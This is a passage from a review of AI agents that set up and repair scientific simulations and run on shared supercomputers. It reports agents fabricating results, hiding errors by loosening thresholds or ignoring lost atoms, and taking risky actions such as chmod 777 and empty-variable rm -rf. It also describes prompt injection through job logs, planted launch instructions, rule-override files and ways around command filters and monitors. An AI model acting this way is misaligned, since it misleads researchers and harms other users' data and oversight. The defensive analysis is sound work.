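The effect on the diffusion coefficient, which is the mean-squared displacement divided by $6t$, is easy to derive. Let $\Delta\mathbf{r}_i$ be the displacement of ion $i$, let $\overline{\Delta\mathbf{r}}$ be the average over the $N$ ions, and let $s$ be the true mean-squared displacement. If the ions move independently, then

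$$\left\langle\left|\Delta\mathbf{r}_i-\overline{\Delta\mathbf{r}}\right|^2\right\rangle = s\left(1-\frac{2}{N}+\frac{1}{N}\right)=s\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)$$

The $-2/N$ term appears because each ion contributes to the average that the program subtracts from it, and the $+1/N$ term is the mean square of that average. The diffusion coefficient is therefore too low by a fraction $1/N$, or 10% for ten ions. The error is larger if the ions tend to move together.

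A 10% error looks like ordinary scatter, and the displacement still grows in a straight line, so the result passes the $R^2$ test. The loss falls from 20% in a box with 5 ions to 5% in a box with 20, which could make lithium appear to move faster in the more concentrated solution. Running the faulty command on a single ion exposes the error, because it returns exactly zero.

**Thermal conductivity.** The usual (Green–Kubo) method calculates conductivity from how long fluctuations in the heat flux persist. The flux in a box of volume $V$ is

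$$\mathbf{J}=\frac{1}{V}\left[\sum_i e_i\mathbf{v}_i-\sum_i \mathbf{S}_i\mathbf{v}_i\right]$$

The first sum is the energy $e_i$ that each atom carries as it moves with velocity $\mathbf{v}_i$. The second is the energy that atoms pass to their neighbours through forces, so $\mathbf{S}_i$ should contain only the part of each atom's stress that comes from forces, known as the virial. LAMMPS restricts the stress to this part only if the script includes the word "virial". The agent often left this word out, so LAMMPS also included the kinetic part of the stress, even though the first sum already accounts for the atoms' kinetic energy.

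This omission caused all the silent errors the experts found in the task. The critic caught it by comparing the script with the manual page on heat flux. The low baseline may somewhat understate the agent's ability, because Park and colleagues removed the manual's example script for this calculation so that the agent could not copy it.

The copper deposition task requires the agent to divide the slab into a fixed layer, a layer at constant temperature and a layer that moves freely. Most failures came from the region in which new copper atoms appear. LAMMPS restricts this region, but the manual describes the restriction on the page for deposition, not the page for regions. The annotator reads one page at a time and could not connect the two pages, while stronger models often could.

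The copper task had the lowest pass rates, but its main error is easy to notice, which makes it less dangerous than the lithium task. In the five baseline lithium scripts that the experts graded, every error was silent. A user who judged difficulty by the number of crashes would have trusted the agent most on the lithium task, where it was almost always wrong.

The gain from annotation is consistent with a result from *MatTools* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark based on a Python library for materials analysis. The tested models did better with documentation written by a language model than with either the human-written manual or the source code. Manuals written for people leave out a lot. But the models in that study were from the GPT-4o era, and an annotator can also be wrong, though Paimon's gave correct guidance in 187 of 190 cases on a separate task.

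### Wrong styles and generic values in 240 scripts

In *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages*, Holbrook, Verduzco and Strachan (2026) left more of the choices to the model. They gave eight models three short descriptions like those in a paper's methods section: holding aluminium at 300 K, heating nickel from 300 K to 2,500 K, and firing a niobium projectile into a niobium target at 2 km/s. Each model wrote ten scripts per task and could not search the manual or correct its scripts.

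Software checked each script's syntax and ran the script for ten steps. If the run failed, the software replaced the force field with a dummy that exerts no forces, to test whether the force-field lines caused the failure. Scripts that ran successfully then had to meet a list of physical criteria.

| Task (80 scripts each) | Valid syntax | Ran, with a dummy force field if necessary | Fully correct as written |
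|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium at 300 K | 76 | 67 | 58 |
| Heating nickel | 69 | 57 | 23 |
| Niobium impact | 48 | 13 | 1 |

The five models from August 2024 to August 2025 got 27% of their scripts fully correct. The three from March and April 2026 got 46%, and Claude Opus 4.7 did best with 20 of 30, but experts had not verified these newer scores. GPT-5 wrote the only correct niobium script, and none of the 2026 models wrote one in 30 attempts.

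The most common mistake was choosing the wrong force-field style, which affected nearly a third of the older models' scripts. LAMMPS has several closely related styles for metals, and each reads its own file format. Models often wrote "eam" when the file required "eam/alloy". This error is usually easy to notice because LAMMPS cannot read the file. The models had to infer the format from a citation, while an agent that can open the file would have better evidence of its format.

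Generic default values are more troubling. Some scripts set the lattice constant, the spacing of the crystal's repeating unit, to 1 Å, although aluminium's is about 4 Å. Some had time steps or damping times that were wrong by orders of magnitude. In the impact task, models often wrote the projectile's speed of 2 km/s as 2000, its value in metres per second. The LAMMPS script used ångströms per picosecond, in which 2 km/s is 20, so the projectile flew a hundred times too fast.

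The instructions may have encouraged some of these defaults. They prohibited assuming any value not in the description, but none of the descriptions gave a lattice constant, so a model could not write a correct script without breaking the instruction. A user can avoid this conflict by saying which values the agent should look up.

Holbrook and colleagues also packaged the automatic checks as a tool that an agent can call while it writes. Claude Opus 4.7 got all three tasks right with the tool, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got two. Six runs are too few to give a success rate, and the tool may not explain much of the result because the agents made few repairs. Sonnet's failed niobium script multiplied the box dimensions by the lattice spacing once too often, which made the system 3.3 times too large in each direction. The script passed every automatic check, but looking at a picture of the box would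 have revealed the mistake.

Some unusual values are correct. Opus gave the aluminium atoms starting velocities for 600 K in a 300 K simulation, and the expert accepted the script. In a perfect crystal, about half of the initial kinetic energy soon turns into potential energy, so starting at twice the target temperature is common practice. Sonnet doubled the usual time step for nickel to 2 fs and also adjusted the number of steps. If it had changed only the time step, the metal would have heated at half the requested rate.

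### Coupled settings and shared mistakes

Settings in density functional theory also depend on one another. *INCARBench* (2026) tested 19 model configurations on VASP's main input file. Several chose most individual settings correctly, but far fewer got every setting that the task depended on right. Errors clustered in magnetic materials and in calculations that add a correction, called U, for electrons that stay close to one atom. VASP matches U values to elements by the order of the elements in the structure file, so correct values listed in the wrong order are applied to the wrong elements. When asked to repair a faulty file, models also tended to change settings that were already valid.

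A second model may not notice a wrong setting, so agreement between two models is weak evidence that the setting is right. *CompMat-Bench* (2026) gave several agents 94 single tasks in computational materials science, and two or more agents failed on 14 of them. On six of those 14, the failing agents wrote the same wrong input. For a compound of vanadium, cobalt and aluminium, agents based on DeepSeek and Gemini both omitted LASPH, a VASP option that the task required for these elements. In another task, all four agents wrote the same LAMMPS line wrongly. *CompMat-Bench* attributes these shared errors to different models lacking the same unwritten knowledge about the software.

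Fixed rules can supply some of that knowledge. *Fine-Tuning Small Language Models for Reliable VASP INCAR Generation* (2026) combines small models with a rule-based corrector called VASPGuard. For a static calculation on tungsten, Qwen3-4B before fine-tuning wrote a generic file with the setting for molecular dynamics. Training fixed that, and the rules then corrected the smearing and the convergence threshold, which raised the score from 25 to 87.5 out of 100. But rules also need to account for the type of calculation. The smearing method used here gives accurate energies for a fixed structure, but it is a poor choice for relaxing a metal because the forces are less reliable. A rule based only on the element would introduce the kind of silent error it was meant to prevent.

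## Running the simulation and repairing failed runs

A simulation often fails on its first run because the program rejects the input, the atoms fly apart or the calculation doesn't converge. The agent then edits something and tries again. This repair loop lets an agent get past errors that would stop an ordinary script. But the loop ends when the run finishes, whether or not the result is right, so a repair can replace an error that stops the run with one that goes unnoticed.

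### How the repair loop works

Most agents follow roughly the same cycle:

1. The program stops with an error, or a monitor stops it.
2. The harness gives the model the error message, the last lines of the log and the current input.
3. The model guesses the cause and edits the input.
4. The program runs again.
5. The loop ends when the run finishes or the agent has used up its attempts.

The last step is the weak one because several edits can make an error message disappear, and only some of them remove its cause. LAMMPS, for example, stops with the message "lost atoms" when atoms escape from the simulated box. The agent can look for overlapping molecules or a time step that is too long, or it can add a one-line option that makes LAMMPS ignore lost atoms. GROMACS, a program used mainly for proteins and other biological molecules, has a similar option to proceed despite warnings. The loop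 treats all of these edits as successes, and the ones that hide the problem are often the quickest.

### How a repair hides an error

In an invented failure from the running example, the procedure requires the agent to relax the packed box until the largest force on any atom is below 2.0 eV/Å. Two molecules overlap, and the relaxation gets stuck.

| Attempt | What happens | The agent's edit | Condition of the simulation |
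|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relaxation stalls at 18 eV/Å | Raises the force threshold from 2 to 20 eV/Å | The molecules still overlap |
| 2 | Relaxation "converges", then the next stage loses atoms | Makes the thermostat act twenty times faster | Excess heat disappears before the run can crash |
| 3 | The run finishes at 298 K | None | A molecule may have broken, and the thermostat disturbs the ions' motion |

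A short calculation shows why the original threshold mattered. An atom of mass $m$ that starts at rest and feels a force $F$ for one time step $\Delta t$ gains the kinetic energy

$$E=\frac{(F\,\Delta t)^2}{2m}$$

A force of 18 eV/Å gives a stationary hydrogen atom with the mass of tritium 2.1 eV of kinetic energy in one 2 fs step, more than fifty times an atom's average thermal energy at 298 K. A few such steps can break a chemical bond. At 2.0 eV/Å, the gain is only 0.03 eV, less than the average thermal energy.

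The first edit therefore moved the error to the next stage, and the second removed the last visible sign of it. The agent should have packed the box again. With the edits in place, it can fit a straight line to the ions' displacement and report a diffusion coefficient for a damaged liquid. Comparing the final input with the approved plan would expose both edits, and counting the molecules before and after the run would show any damage.

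The same thing can happen in density functional theory. If the energy keeps jumping by 50 meV between iterations, an agent can raise the convergence threshold to 100 meV and the program will report success. An error of that size could change the answer to the carbon monoxide problem.

### More finished runs, and more wrong ones

*CFDLLMBench* (Somasekharan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of a repair loop. The benchmark includes FoamBench, a set of OpenFOAM tasks that Yin and colleagues later used to test EasyFoam. Of FoamBench's 126 cases, 110 are variations on 11 tutorials, and experts wrote the other 16 to require new geometries and meshes.

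The main tests used Foam-Agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The agent retrieves files from similar simulations for the model to use, and its reviewer reads the errors and sends the model's files back for another attempt. The counts below are calculated from the published rates for the 110 tutorial-based cases. In the first row, the model wrote all the files from a single prompt.

| Set-up | Finished | Accurate | Finished but not accurate |
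|---|---|---|---|
| Neither aid | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Retrieval only | 41 | 22 | 19 |
| Reviewer only | 52 | 27 | 25 |
| Both | 92 | 37 | 55 |

Both aids help, but adding the reviewer to retrieval increased the number of finished cases by 51 and the number of accurate cases by only 15. The number of finished but inaccurate cases nearly tripled, and the share of finished cases that were accurate fell from 54% to 40%. The cases that needed repair were probably harder, which would explain part of the drop. Even so, users have less reason to trust that a finished run is correct.

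The accuracy standard was also generous. A case passed if its normalised mean squared error was at most 10%. Because the errors are squared, this allows a typical deviation of about 32% from the reference solution. A 1% limit, which allows a typical deviation of 10%, would have lowered the success rate from 34% to 26%.

Somasekharan and colleagues attribute the inaccurate results to misread prompts, unsuitable numerical schemes and inconsistent treatment of the boundaries. In one of the expert-written cases, the agent built the wrong geometry for a flow past two squares, although the prompt gave their positions. A reviewer that works from error messages is unlikely to catch such mistakes.

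The value of retrieval depended on the agent. Another system, MetaOpenFOAM, solved 15 of the 110 cases with both retrieval and the reviewer, 16 without retrieval, and only one without the reviewer. With newer models, many runs still finish without being correct. Fewer than half of the FoamBench cases that EasyFoam finished in 2026 met all the criteria.

### MDGYM: where molecular simulations fail

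Agents in the *MDGYM* tests mostly failed before producing an answer. Kumar and colleagues set 169 problems in LAMMPS and GROMACS, with 303 quantities to find in total. Easy problems require values that the program prints almost directly, such as temperature or total energy. Medium ones require more analysis, and hard ones require special simulations or curve fitting, for example to obtain a viscosity or a diffusion coefficient.

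The agents received the structure and force-field files and worked without supervision. A value passed if it was within 5% of the value from a reference simulation, and a problem counted as solved only if every value passed.

| Agent and model | Easy (57) | Medium (55) | Hard (57) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2-Codex | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder | 1 | 0 | 0 |
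| OpenHands, gpt-oss-20B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best score was 21% on the easy problems and 7% on the medium ones. On the easy problems, Claude Code attempted a simulation 84% of the time but gave an answer only 33% of the time, and Codex attempted one 98% of the time but answered only 37% of the time. More than half of those answers were right. On the hard problems, the agents answered about a quarter of the time, and about one answer in seven was right. An answer to a hard problem therefore deserves much more suspicion, even though the agent had to get past the same kinds of error message to produce it.

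Kumar and colleagues also had a language model read the simulation logs and judge how far each run had got.

| Agent and program | Runs that initialised | Runs that completed production | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, LAMMPS | 58 | 34 | 41% |
| Claude Code, LAMMPS | 48 | 25 | 48% |
| Claude Code, GROMACS | 70 | 33 | 53% |
| Codex, GROMACS | 55 | 15 | 73% |

GROMACS describes a system in several files that have to agree. The most common GROMACS error, at 29%, was a mismatch between the file with the atoms' positions and the topology, which lists the atoms, their bonds and their force-field parameters. In LAMMPS, about three quarters of the errors were faults in the input script. Another 14% were lost-atom errors, which are the easiest for an agent to silence.

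Kumar and colleagues attribute the failures more to a lack of physical understanding than to weak coding. The error counts only partly support this, because they cover errors that produced a message, and the programs caught most of those before the simulation began. The high share of wrong answers on hard problems is better evidence, because in those cases the agent had produced a number.

#### Invented answers and early exits

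The two open models failed in different ways. Qwen3-Coder gave an answer in 58% of the easy problems but attempted a simulation in only 23%, so it answered at least 35% of them without attempting a run. Fabricated answers made up 46% of the errors in its failed attempts. The rule for detecting fabrication also counted answers whose log contained error lines, so it could include cases where the agent crashed once and then made a proper repair. This may make the 46% figure too high, but it does not affect the gap between 58% and 23%.

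Early abandonment, in which the agent stops without an answer while it still has time, made up 82% of gpt-oss-20B's errors. These failures waste the user's time but do little harm to the science, since nobody can mistake a missing answer for a result.

The instructions may have encouraged the agent to make up values, because they required a final response containing only the names of the quantities and their values, which left no place to report that the simulation had failed. An agent used for research should have an explicit way to return "no result" and give the reason.

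#### Are the scores too harsh?

The time limit is the most serious objection. Each agent had 300 seconds plus three times the duration of the reference simulation. In the published example the reference took 1,050 seconds, so the agent had 3,450 seconds, or nearly an hour. If the reference took ten seconds, the agent had five and a half minutes to read the task, write the files, run them and repair them. None of the five error categories covers running out of time, so it is hard to tell how many agents failed only because they were slow. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the limit may disadvantage agents that plan at length. Scores would probably be higher with several hours per problem.

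The 5% tolerance matters less. The human experts mentioned earlier met it for 87 of 95 quantities. The problems require 1.8 quantities on average, so experts with that success rate would completely solve roughly 85% of them if their misses were independent. This is only an estimate, since the experts did not attempt the whole benchmark, but strict scoring cannot explain most of the gap between 85% and 21%. For some quantities, the tolerance is too loose. Average temperature, for example, appears in 87 problems, and a thermostat can hold it near the requested value while the rest of the simulation goes wrong.

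The age of the models is harder to correct for. Kumar and colleagues ran the tests in April and May 2026, and newer models have since replaced those they used, so the scores should not be taken as a current agent's failure rate. The pattern of losses is more likely to last than the percentages, because it comes partly from how the programs report errors.

### AutoDFT: repairing failures and rejecting results

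A repair loop can also examine runs that finish. *AutoDFT* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for VASP calculations. The system uses simple rules to check the convergence log every ten minutes. A language model also reads the log when the rules find a problem, and at longer intervals otherwise. If a step fails, a recovery agent has up to three attempts to repair it. Once a step has converged, a "reflector" judges whether the result is physically plausible, and can accept it, repeat the step or change the rest of the plan.

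Yang and colleagues tested three versions of AutoDFT on 34 tasks from the VASP documentation, running each version three times with Gemini 3.1 Pro. A task succeeded if its outputs converged and passed the benchmark's checks.

| Version | Average success | GPU-hours per task |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and settings fixed in advance | 76.5% | 12.4 |
| The same, with repair by a language model | 81.4% | 22.2 |
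| Full system | 91.2% | 22.6 |

Repair alone solved fewer than two additional tasks on average and nearly doubled the computing time. The full system gained another ten percentage points with almost no extra computation. Some of that gain comes from choosing each step's settings based on earlier results. The reflector also seems to matter. Without it, the system solved 28 tasks instead of 31, although this was a single run.

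The recovery agent succeeded in roughly half of the cases that needed it: 31 of 71 with GPT-5.2, 9 of 17 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 5 of 8 with Gemini. These rates cannot be used to rank the models, because a model that writes better input at the start has fewer and different failures to repair.

GPT-5.2 needed the most repairs and completed the most tasks, 32 of 34. But on 16 materials from a public database, Yang and colleagues found that its band gaps were off by 0.80 eV on average, compared with 0.30 eV for Claude and 0.46 eV for Gemini. With so few materials, one or two could account for much of the difference, and GPT-5.2 did about as well as the others on magnetic moments. The comparison shows that a model can complete most of its tasks and still produce inaccurate values, but it cannot show that repairs caused the errors.

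#### A wrong result that converged

Checking finished results can catch failures that produce no error message, as AutoDFT's work on nickel oxide shows. Nickel oxide is an insulator with a measured band gap of about 4 eV, but AutoDFT's first calculation converged without an error and gave a gap of zero, which would make the material a metal. A loop that looked only for error messages would have reported that value. AutoDFT's reflector rejected it, and the system then changed the U correction, constrained the magnetisation, adjusted the solver and started again from a fresh electron density. After seven steps, the calculation gave an insulator with a gap consistent with the reference calculation.

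This success depended on knowing roughly what the answer should be. The U correction directly affects the size of the gap, so an agent that keeps adjusting U until the result looks right is partly choosing the result. For a new material, the expectation may be wrong, and the same procedure would then reject a correct but unexpected result in favor of a wrong one that matches the expectation. The agent should therefore choose U on grounds that don't depend on the expected result, and should report which results it rejected and why.

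According to its published pseudocode, AutoDFT allows three changes of plan. If the reflector calls for a fourth, the program accepts the current step and moves on, so a result flagged for revision can enter the next calculation. Stopping there and marking the step as unresolved would be safer.

#### A later model on the same tasks

Yang and colleagues repeated the test once with GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model than those in the *MDGYM* tests. It solved 28 of the 34 tasks with a plan made in advance and 31 with the full system, compared with 28 and 32 for GPT-5.2. A single run of 34 tasks is too small to reveal a slight improvement, especially since GPT-5.2 had already solved most of them. But the result is no evidence that a stronger model makes the checks after each step unnecessary, since no model can base its settings on results that do not exist yet.

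These success rates are not directly comparable with the much lower 21% in *MDGYM*. AutoDFT used a framework built for one program, allowed up to four hours for each step, and mostly checked for completion. The *MDGYM* agents were general coding tools with a tighter time limit, and their results had to match reference values. AutoDFT's tasks also come from public documentation that the models may have seen in training.

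### Failure rates without a language model

Automated workflows repaired failed calculations long before language models could. The LatticeMind paper, which describes an agent with validation gates, cites figures for MC3D, a database of crystal structures relaxed with density functional theory. In MC3D, 67.4% of workflows completed on the first run, and 14.5% failed despite automatic error handling. If the other 18.1% completed after an automatic repair, fixed rules repaired 56% of the workflows that did not complete on the first run.

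That is within the range of AutoDFT's recovery rates, although the calculations differ too much for a direct comparison. It also casts some doubt on the conventional baseline in the AutoDFT tests, which solved 23 of 34 tasks and recovered from only one of 12 failures. Either the baseline's rules were less developed than those behind MC3D, or rules work much better on thousands of similar relaxations than on a varied set of tasks, or both.

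Anyone considering an agent for routine relaxations should compare it with a mature workflow that handles errors with fixed rules, not with a script that has no error handling. Fixed rules can also hide an error, for instance by loosening a threshold, but an expert can read them beforehand and knows they will do the same thing every time, whereas an agent's repairs need to be checked after each one.

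### Which repairs need approval

An agent can make a repair without approval if the repaired calculation is at least as strict as the planned one and describes the same physics. Many common repairs meet both conditions.

| Failure | The agent may do this alone | A person should approve this |
|---|---|---|
| Input rejected | Correct a misspelled command or file path | Change the force field, pseudopotential or boundary conditions |
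| Job ran out of time or memory | Restart from the last saved state, or request more memory within the agreed budget | Use fewer atoms, a coarser mesh or a shorter run |
| Atoms lost or energy diverging | Repack the box, relax it further, or shorten the time step and add steps to cover the same time | Ignore lost atoms, change the thermostat or limit the atoms' speed |
| Calculation does not converge | Allow more iterations, or use a more cautious solver with the same threshold | Loosen the threshold, or change the functional, U or the magnetic state |
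| Result looks implausible | Repeat the calculation with stricter settings | Change the physical model until the result looks right |

The left-hand repairs still need a record because a different solver may converge to a different electronic state, and correcting a rejected line can change its meaning. AutoDFT saves the output of each failed attempt before it tries again. This practice is worth copying, provided the input files are saved too. The harness can then compare the final input with the approved plan and block the next stage if a protected setting has changed.

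The order in which the agent looks for causes matters too. AutoDFT's instructions for handling a positive total energy, which usually means that something is badly wrong, are a good example to follow. The agent must first consider whether the material is a metal, then whether the smearing suits it, then whether any atoms are too close together. It may adjust the convergence settings only after these checks.

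Repairing one simulation in a series can also make its result incomparable with the others. Suppose the simulation of one electrolyte out of ten fails and runs only with a different thermostat. Before approving the change, the researcher can rerun one of the nine successful simulations with the new thermostat. If its diffusion coefficient shifts by more than the normal variation between runs, the value from the repaired simulation is not comparable with the other nine.

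## Giving an agent access to a shared supercomputer

Large simulations usually run on a cluster, a group of connected computers that many researchers share. An agent's mistakes there can use up a research group's computing time, slow down other people's work or delete their data. In most cases the agent works under the account of the researcher who started it, so it can do whatever that researcher can.

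### How a cluster works

Users connect to a login node, a shared computer for editing files, compiling programs and preparing jobs. Simulations run on compute nodes, which the user requests by sending the scheduler, often Slurm, a script specifying how many nodes the job needs and for how long. The scheduler keeps the job in a queue until enough nodes are free, and stops it if it exceeds the requested time. It deducts the job's computing time from the project's allocation, a fixed amount often counted in node-hours (one node for one hour). All the nodes use the same file system, in which some directories belong to one person and others to a whole project.

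Shared supercomputers are set up on the assumption that users work at human speed. Zheng, Marthen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents*, analysed almost four weeks of logs from Harvard's FASRC cluster in July 2026. Users who ran coding agents made up 19.5% of the observed users but accounted for 55.8% of submitted jobs and 42.7% of GPU time. Agents issued a median of 3.5 commands per minute, compared with 0.17 for people. The logs cover all kinds of research, not just simulation, and people who adopt agents may have been heavier users to begin with. Agents and people also share accounts, so Zheng and colleagues had to use the program that launched each command to infer whether an agent or a person had issued it.

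### The cost of a job that cannot succeed

Suppose an agent requests 64 nodes for 24 hours. If the job crashes in the first minute, it costs about one node-hour. A job that hangs is much more expensive, because it occupies its nodes until the time limit and uses 64 × 24 = 1,536 node-hours. If the agent treats the timeout as bad luck and automatically resubmits the same job ten times, the resubmissions use

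$$10 \times 64 \times 24 = 15{,}360\ \text{node-hours}$$

on top of the first attempt. The project pays for all of it. CSCS's *Using coding agents on Alps*, guidance from the Swiss national supercomputing centre, states that the centre bills agent-launched jobs to the user's project.

A limit of 2,000 node-hours across all jobs would let the first job run but prevent the second from starting. A limit on the size of each job would not help, because each of the eleven jobs is acceptable on its own. A ten-minute trial on two nodes uses a third of a node-hour and would expose many faults beforehand, though not those that appear only on 64 nodes or after several hours.

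The Harvard logs suggest that ten identical resubmissions are more likely to come from an automatic retry rule, or from a series of new sessions, than from one agent that can still see the earlier error. After a job ran out of memory, agents resubmitted it with the same memory request only 3% of the time, compared with 40% for people. But agents forget between sessions, and 57% of the agent users who had failed jobs had at least one failure that recurred in the same form on a separate occasion. An easy remedy is to save a note about each failure where the agent will read it in its next session.

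An agent can also burden the scheduler by submitting many small jobs, because the scheduler has to process every one, even if the jobs are short. In *YOL-No*, a talk from the University of Wisconsin's computing centre, Ross (2026) gives the example of an agent that submits 10,000 separate jobs because the user asked it to "run at scale".

### Harm to other users

Zheng and colleagues saw agents run computations directly on login nodes, which takes processing power from everyone who is logged in. Agents also put an unusual load on the shared file system. They listed whole directory trees about eight times as often per user as people did, and each file in such a listing can require several requests to the storage servers. A sample instruction file for agents from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) includes a warning that commands that use few resources on a laptop can slow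 the system for every other user.

**Exposed credentials.** If an agent includes an access token in a command, other people on the same login node may be able to read it in the list of running programs. The token can also end up in the command history, a job script or a log. In three weeks, the Harvard team found 127 exposed API keys, which give programs access to online services. Harvard does not allow personal accounts or API keys for work on the cluster, according to the Kempner Institute's *Using Agentic AI on the Cluster*.

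An agent that gets a "permission denied" error may run `chmod 777`, which removes the error but lets anyone who can reach the file read, change or run it. Another user could then edit the input of the next simulation.

An agent asked to "serve the results" may start a notebook server that accepts connections from other machines. At Harvard, one server exposed the cluster to the public internet without a password.

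An agent with access to a shared supercomputer can delete data by mistake. Agent users ran the forced-delete command `rm -f` about 101 times each, compared with 18 times for other users, though many of these commands probably removed temporary files. The command `rm -rf $VAR/` is more worrying. It deletes the directory whose name is stored in a variable, but in 3.5% of its uses the variable was empty, so the command became `rm -rf /`, which targets the root of the entire file system. Common versions of `rm` refuse to run `rm -rf /`, but they do run `rm -rf /*`, which deletes whatever the account has permission to delete, and that can include a project's shared data.

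These counts show that agents take such risks on a real cluster. They do not show how often the result was lasting damage.

### Valid credentials and hostile instructions

An agent can also do harm because somebody has misled it. Li (2026), in *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior*, describes one such case, the hijacked authorized agent. A user asks an agent to find out why a job in project A failed, which requires reading the job's log. The log contains a prompt injection that leads the agent to read files from project B or submit an unrelated job. The user belongs to both projects and may submit jobs, so the operating system and scheduler treat either action as permitted.

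The attacker needs no password or administrator rights, only some influence over what the agent reads. Li lists five routes:

- scientific files, including result files and the metadata stored in them;
- job output, error messages and accounting notes;
- the description or output of a tool;
- shared scratch directories and caches;
- messages from another agent.

A shared directory is especially useful to an attacker because text planted there can remain for weeks before an agent reads it. The agent cannot ignore logs, because it needs the evidence in them to repair a job.

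Li argues that existing controls are poorly suited to this case because none of them records what the user asked the agent to do today. Passwords and permissions determine what an account may do, and accounting records show how much computing time it used. The paper describes a threat and reports no attack success rates. Li is developing a benchmark, TaskBound, to measure them.

In the Harvard logs, 77.2% of agent users had an agent that fetched something from outside the cluster, and 58.1% had one that downloaded from a code host or package registry. Only 15.6% had one that ran a web search. An attacker would therefore reach more agents through a software package's installation notes than through a search result.

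### Comparing the controls

The table applies five controls to two of the cases above, the hopeless job and the poisoned log.

| Control | Stops ten resubmissions? | Keeps the agent out of project B? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate agent account | Only if it has its own budget | Yes, if the account belongs only to project A | Creating and maintaining accounts |
| Quota or budget | Yes, when the budget runs out | No | Blocks some legitimate large jobs |
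| Approval before submission | Yes, if the user reads the request | No, because reading files needs no job | The user's time |
| Checks on shell commands | Only if they keep count of earlier jobs | Only if a rule covers the directory | Maintaining rules, false refusals |
| Behavioural attestation | Unlikely, if each job stays within its limits | No, but it can detect the access | Monitoring every node, one profile per task |

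#### Separate accounts

Giving the agent a separate account is the most direct way to prevent the problem in Li's example, because ordinary file permissions would then keep the agent out of project B. The centre could also tell the agent's jobs from the user's and disable the agent without disabling the user's account. But someone has to decide in advance what the agent will need, which is hard in exploratory research.

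*PegasusAI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a web portal to shared computers with the opposite design. Every agent runs and submits jobs to the scheduler under its user's identity. This means it is always clear who is responsible, but the agent can use all of that person's permissions. The portal asks for approval before actions that change something. The paper's case studies show that the portal can run real scientific workflows, but they include no attacks and no comparison with separate accounts. The claim that separate accounts reduce harm in practice therefore remains untested.

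#### Quotas and a launch gate

Quotas work with any agent, and neither the agent nor the user can opt out. Ross calls them a blunt instrument that is painful to tune. The approved plan is a good starting point for setting one. If each electrolyte in the running example takes about 12 hours on a graphics processor, ten take about 120 hours, and a quota of 150 hours leaves enough time to rerun two of them in full.

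*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (Metere, 2026) combines a node-hour budget with a launch gate, which reads each command before it reaches the scheduler. The gate checks the requested program, number of processes and running time against a written policy, and blocks any launch command it cannot fully interpret. In the test, 16 agents each had to simulate a simple fluid in LAMMPS at a different temperature. Four of them also received planted instructions, such as to start a job with 64 processes when the policy allowed one. Over five runs, the gate blocked all 24 planted launches and allowed all 108 legitimate ones.

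This evidence is encouraging but limited. Metere works for the company that makes the system, and the test used a single computer and a small model. The planted launches that the paper describes in detail also broke simple rules, so the test shows that the gate enforces its policy, but not that it can recognise a harmful job that the policy allows. Reading commands correctly is also hard. An early version took a request for two nodes with 32 processes each to mean two processes instead of 64.

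The same experiment shows that such a gate does little to prevent scientific errors. The policy permitted all of the simulations behind the following errors. In the best run, only five of the 16 agents reported a pressure within 1% of the value in their own log. In an earlier run, 12 agents simulated the fluid at the default temperature instead of the assigned one, and those that gave an answer labelled it with the assigned temperature.

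#### Approval by the user

An approval prompt lets the user catch a wrong node count before the job runs, but only if they read the request. At the median rate in the Harvard logs, an agent that asked before every command would interrupt its user every 17 seconds. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls the resulting habit of approving requests without reading them "consent fatigue". Ross adds that some users then turn off the prompts.

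It is better for the agent to ask for approval rarely and to show the total computing time when it does. A reviewer can judge "64 nodes for 24 hours, 1,536 node-hours, third attempt" more easily than a forty-line script. None of these publications measures how many bad jobs a reviewer would catch.

#### Checks on shell commands

On the University of Southern California's clusters, a program checks each action an agent proposes and then blocks it, asks the user or lets it through, according to USC CARC's *AI Coding Agents*. The program blocks heavy computation on login nodes and destructive commands aimed at another group's directory, even where file permissions would allow them. It shows the user each Slurm script before submission.

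The centre tested the checks on hundreds of artificial commands, then ran agents through more than sixty real scenarios and adjusted the rules. It reports no error rate for commands the rules did not anticipate. Users can also avoid the checks by installing their own copy of an agent. More generally, Zheng and colleagues point out that an agent can achieve the same effect as a blocked command through a script that the filter does not examine. They recommend additional limits in the operating system.

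Written instructions to the agent are an even weaker safeguard. Many centres supply a file of cluster rules that agents read at the start of a session, but Ross shows how a user can add a second file with instructions to ignore the first.

#### Behavioural attestation

In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) propose a safeguard against the hijacked agent that Li had described. Before the job starts, the user or a template defines a profile of allowed directories, network addresses, programs and data volumes. On each compute node, a monitor in the operating system records which files the agent opens, which programs it starts and where it connects. Every second, the monitor sends a signed record to a central program, which compares it with the profile. Depending on how severe a violation is, the system can slow the job, withdraw file access, suspend the job or end it.

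Li and colleagues staged four kinds of attack on one node, three times each, and the system detected all twelve. The median delay was half a second, because each attack began halfway through a one-second interval. By the time of detection, the agents had typically sent out between 50 and 519 bytes. In a parallel set of controlled tests, the complete stolen messages were 50 to 521 bytes long, so the theft was practically over when the alarm came. The alarm could still interrupt the copying of a large dataset, but it would come too late to prevent the loss of a password.

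The monitor raised no false alarms in 42 harmless actions. With so few actions, the true rate could still be as high as 7%, and at the pace of the Harvard agents even a 1% rate would mean an alarm about every half hour. The central program used less than 0.06% of a processor's time, but opening and reading files became 24–28% slower in a worst-case test. The centre also has to install the monitor on every node, and someone has to check the profiles, because the system does not flag actions that an overly permissive profile allows. It also does not detect a wrong time step in an allowed directory.

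### Official guidance and local rules

*AI Security and Safety*, the US Department of Energy's advice for research teams in its Genesis Mission programme for using AI in science, recommends starting with read-only access and adding only the permissions the current task needs. The scheduler or operating system has to enforce these limits, because an instruction such as "never delete files" does not stop an agent from deleting them. Where possible, agents should have their own restricted identities and short-lived credentials.

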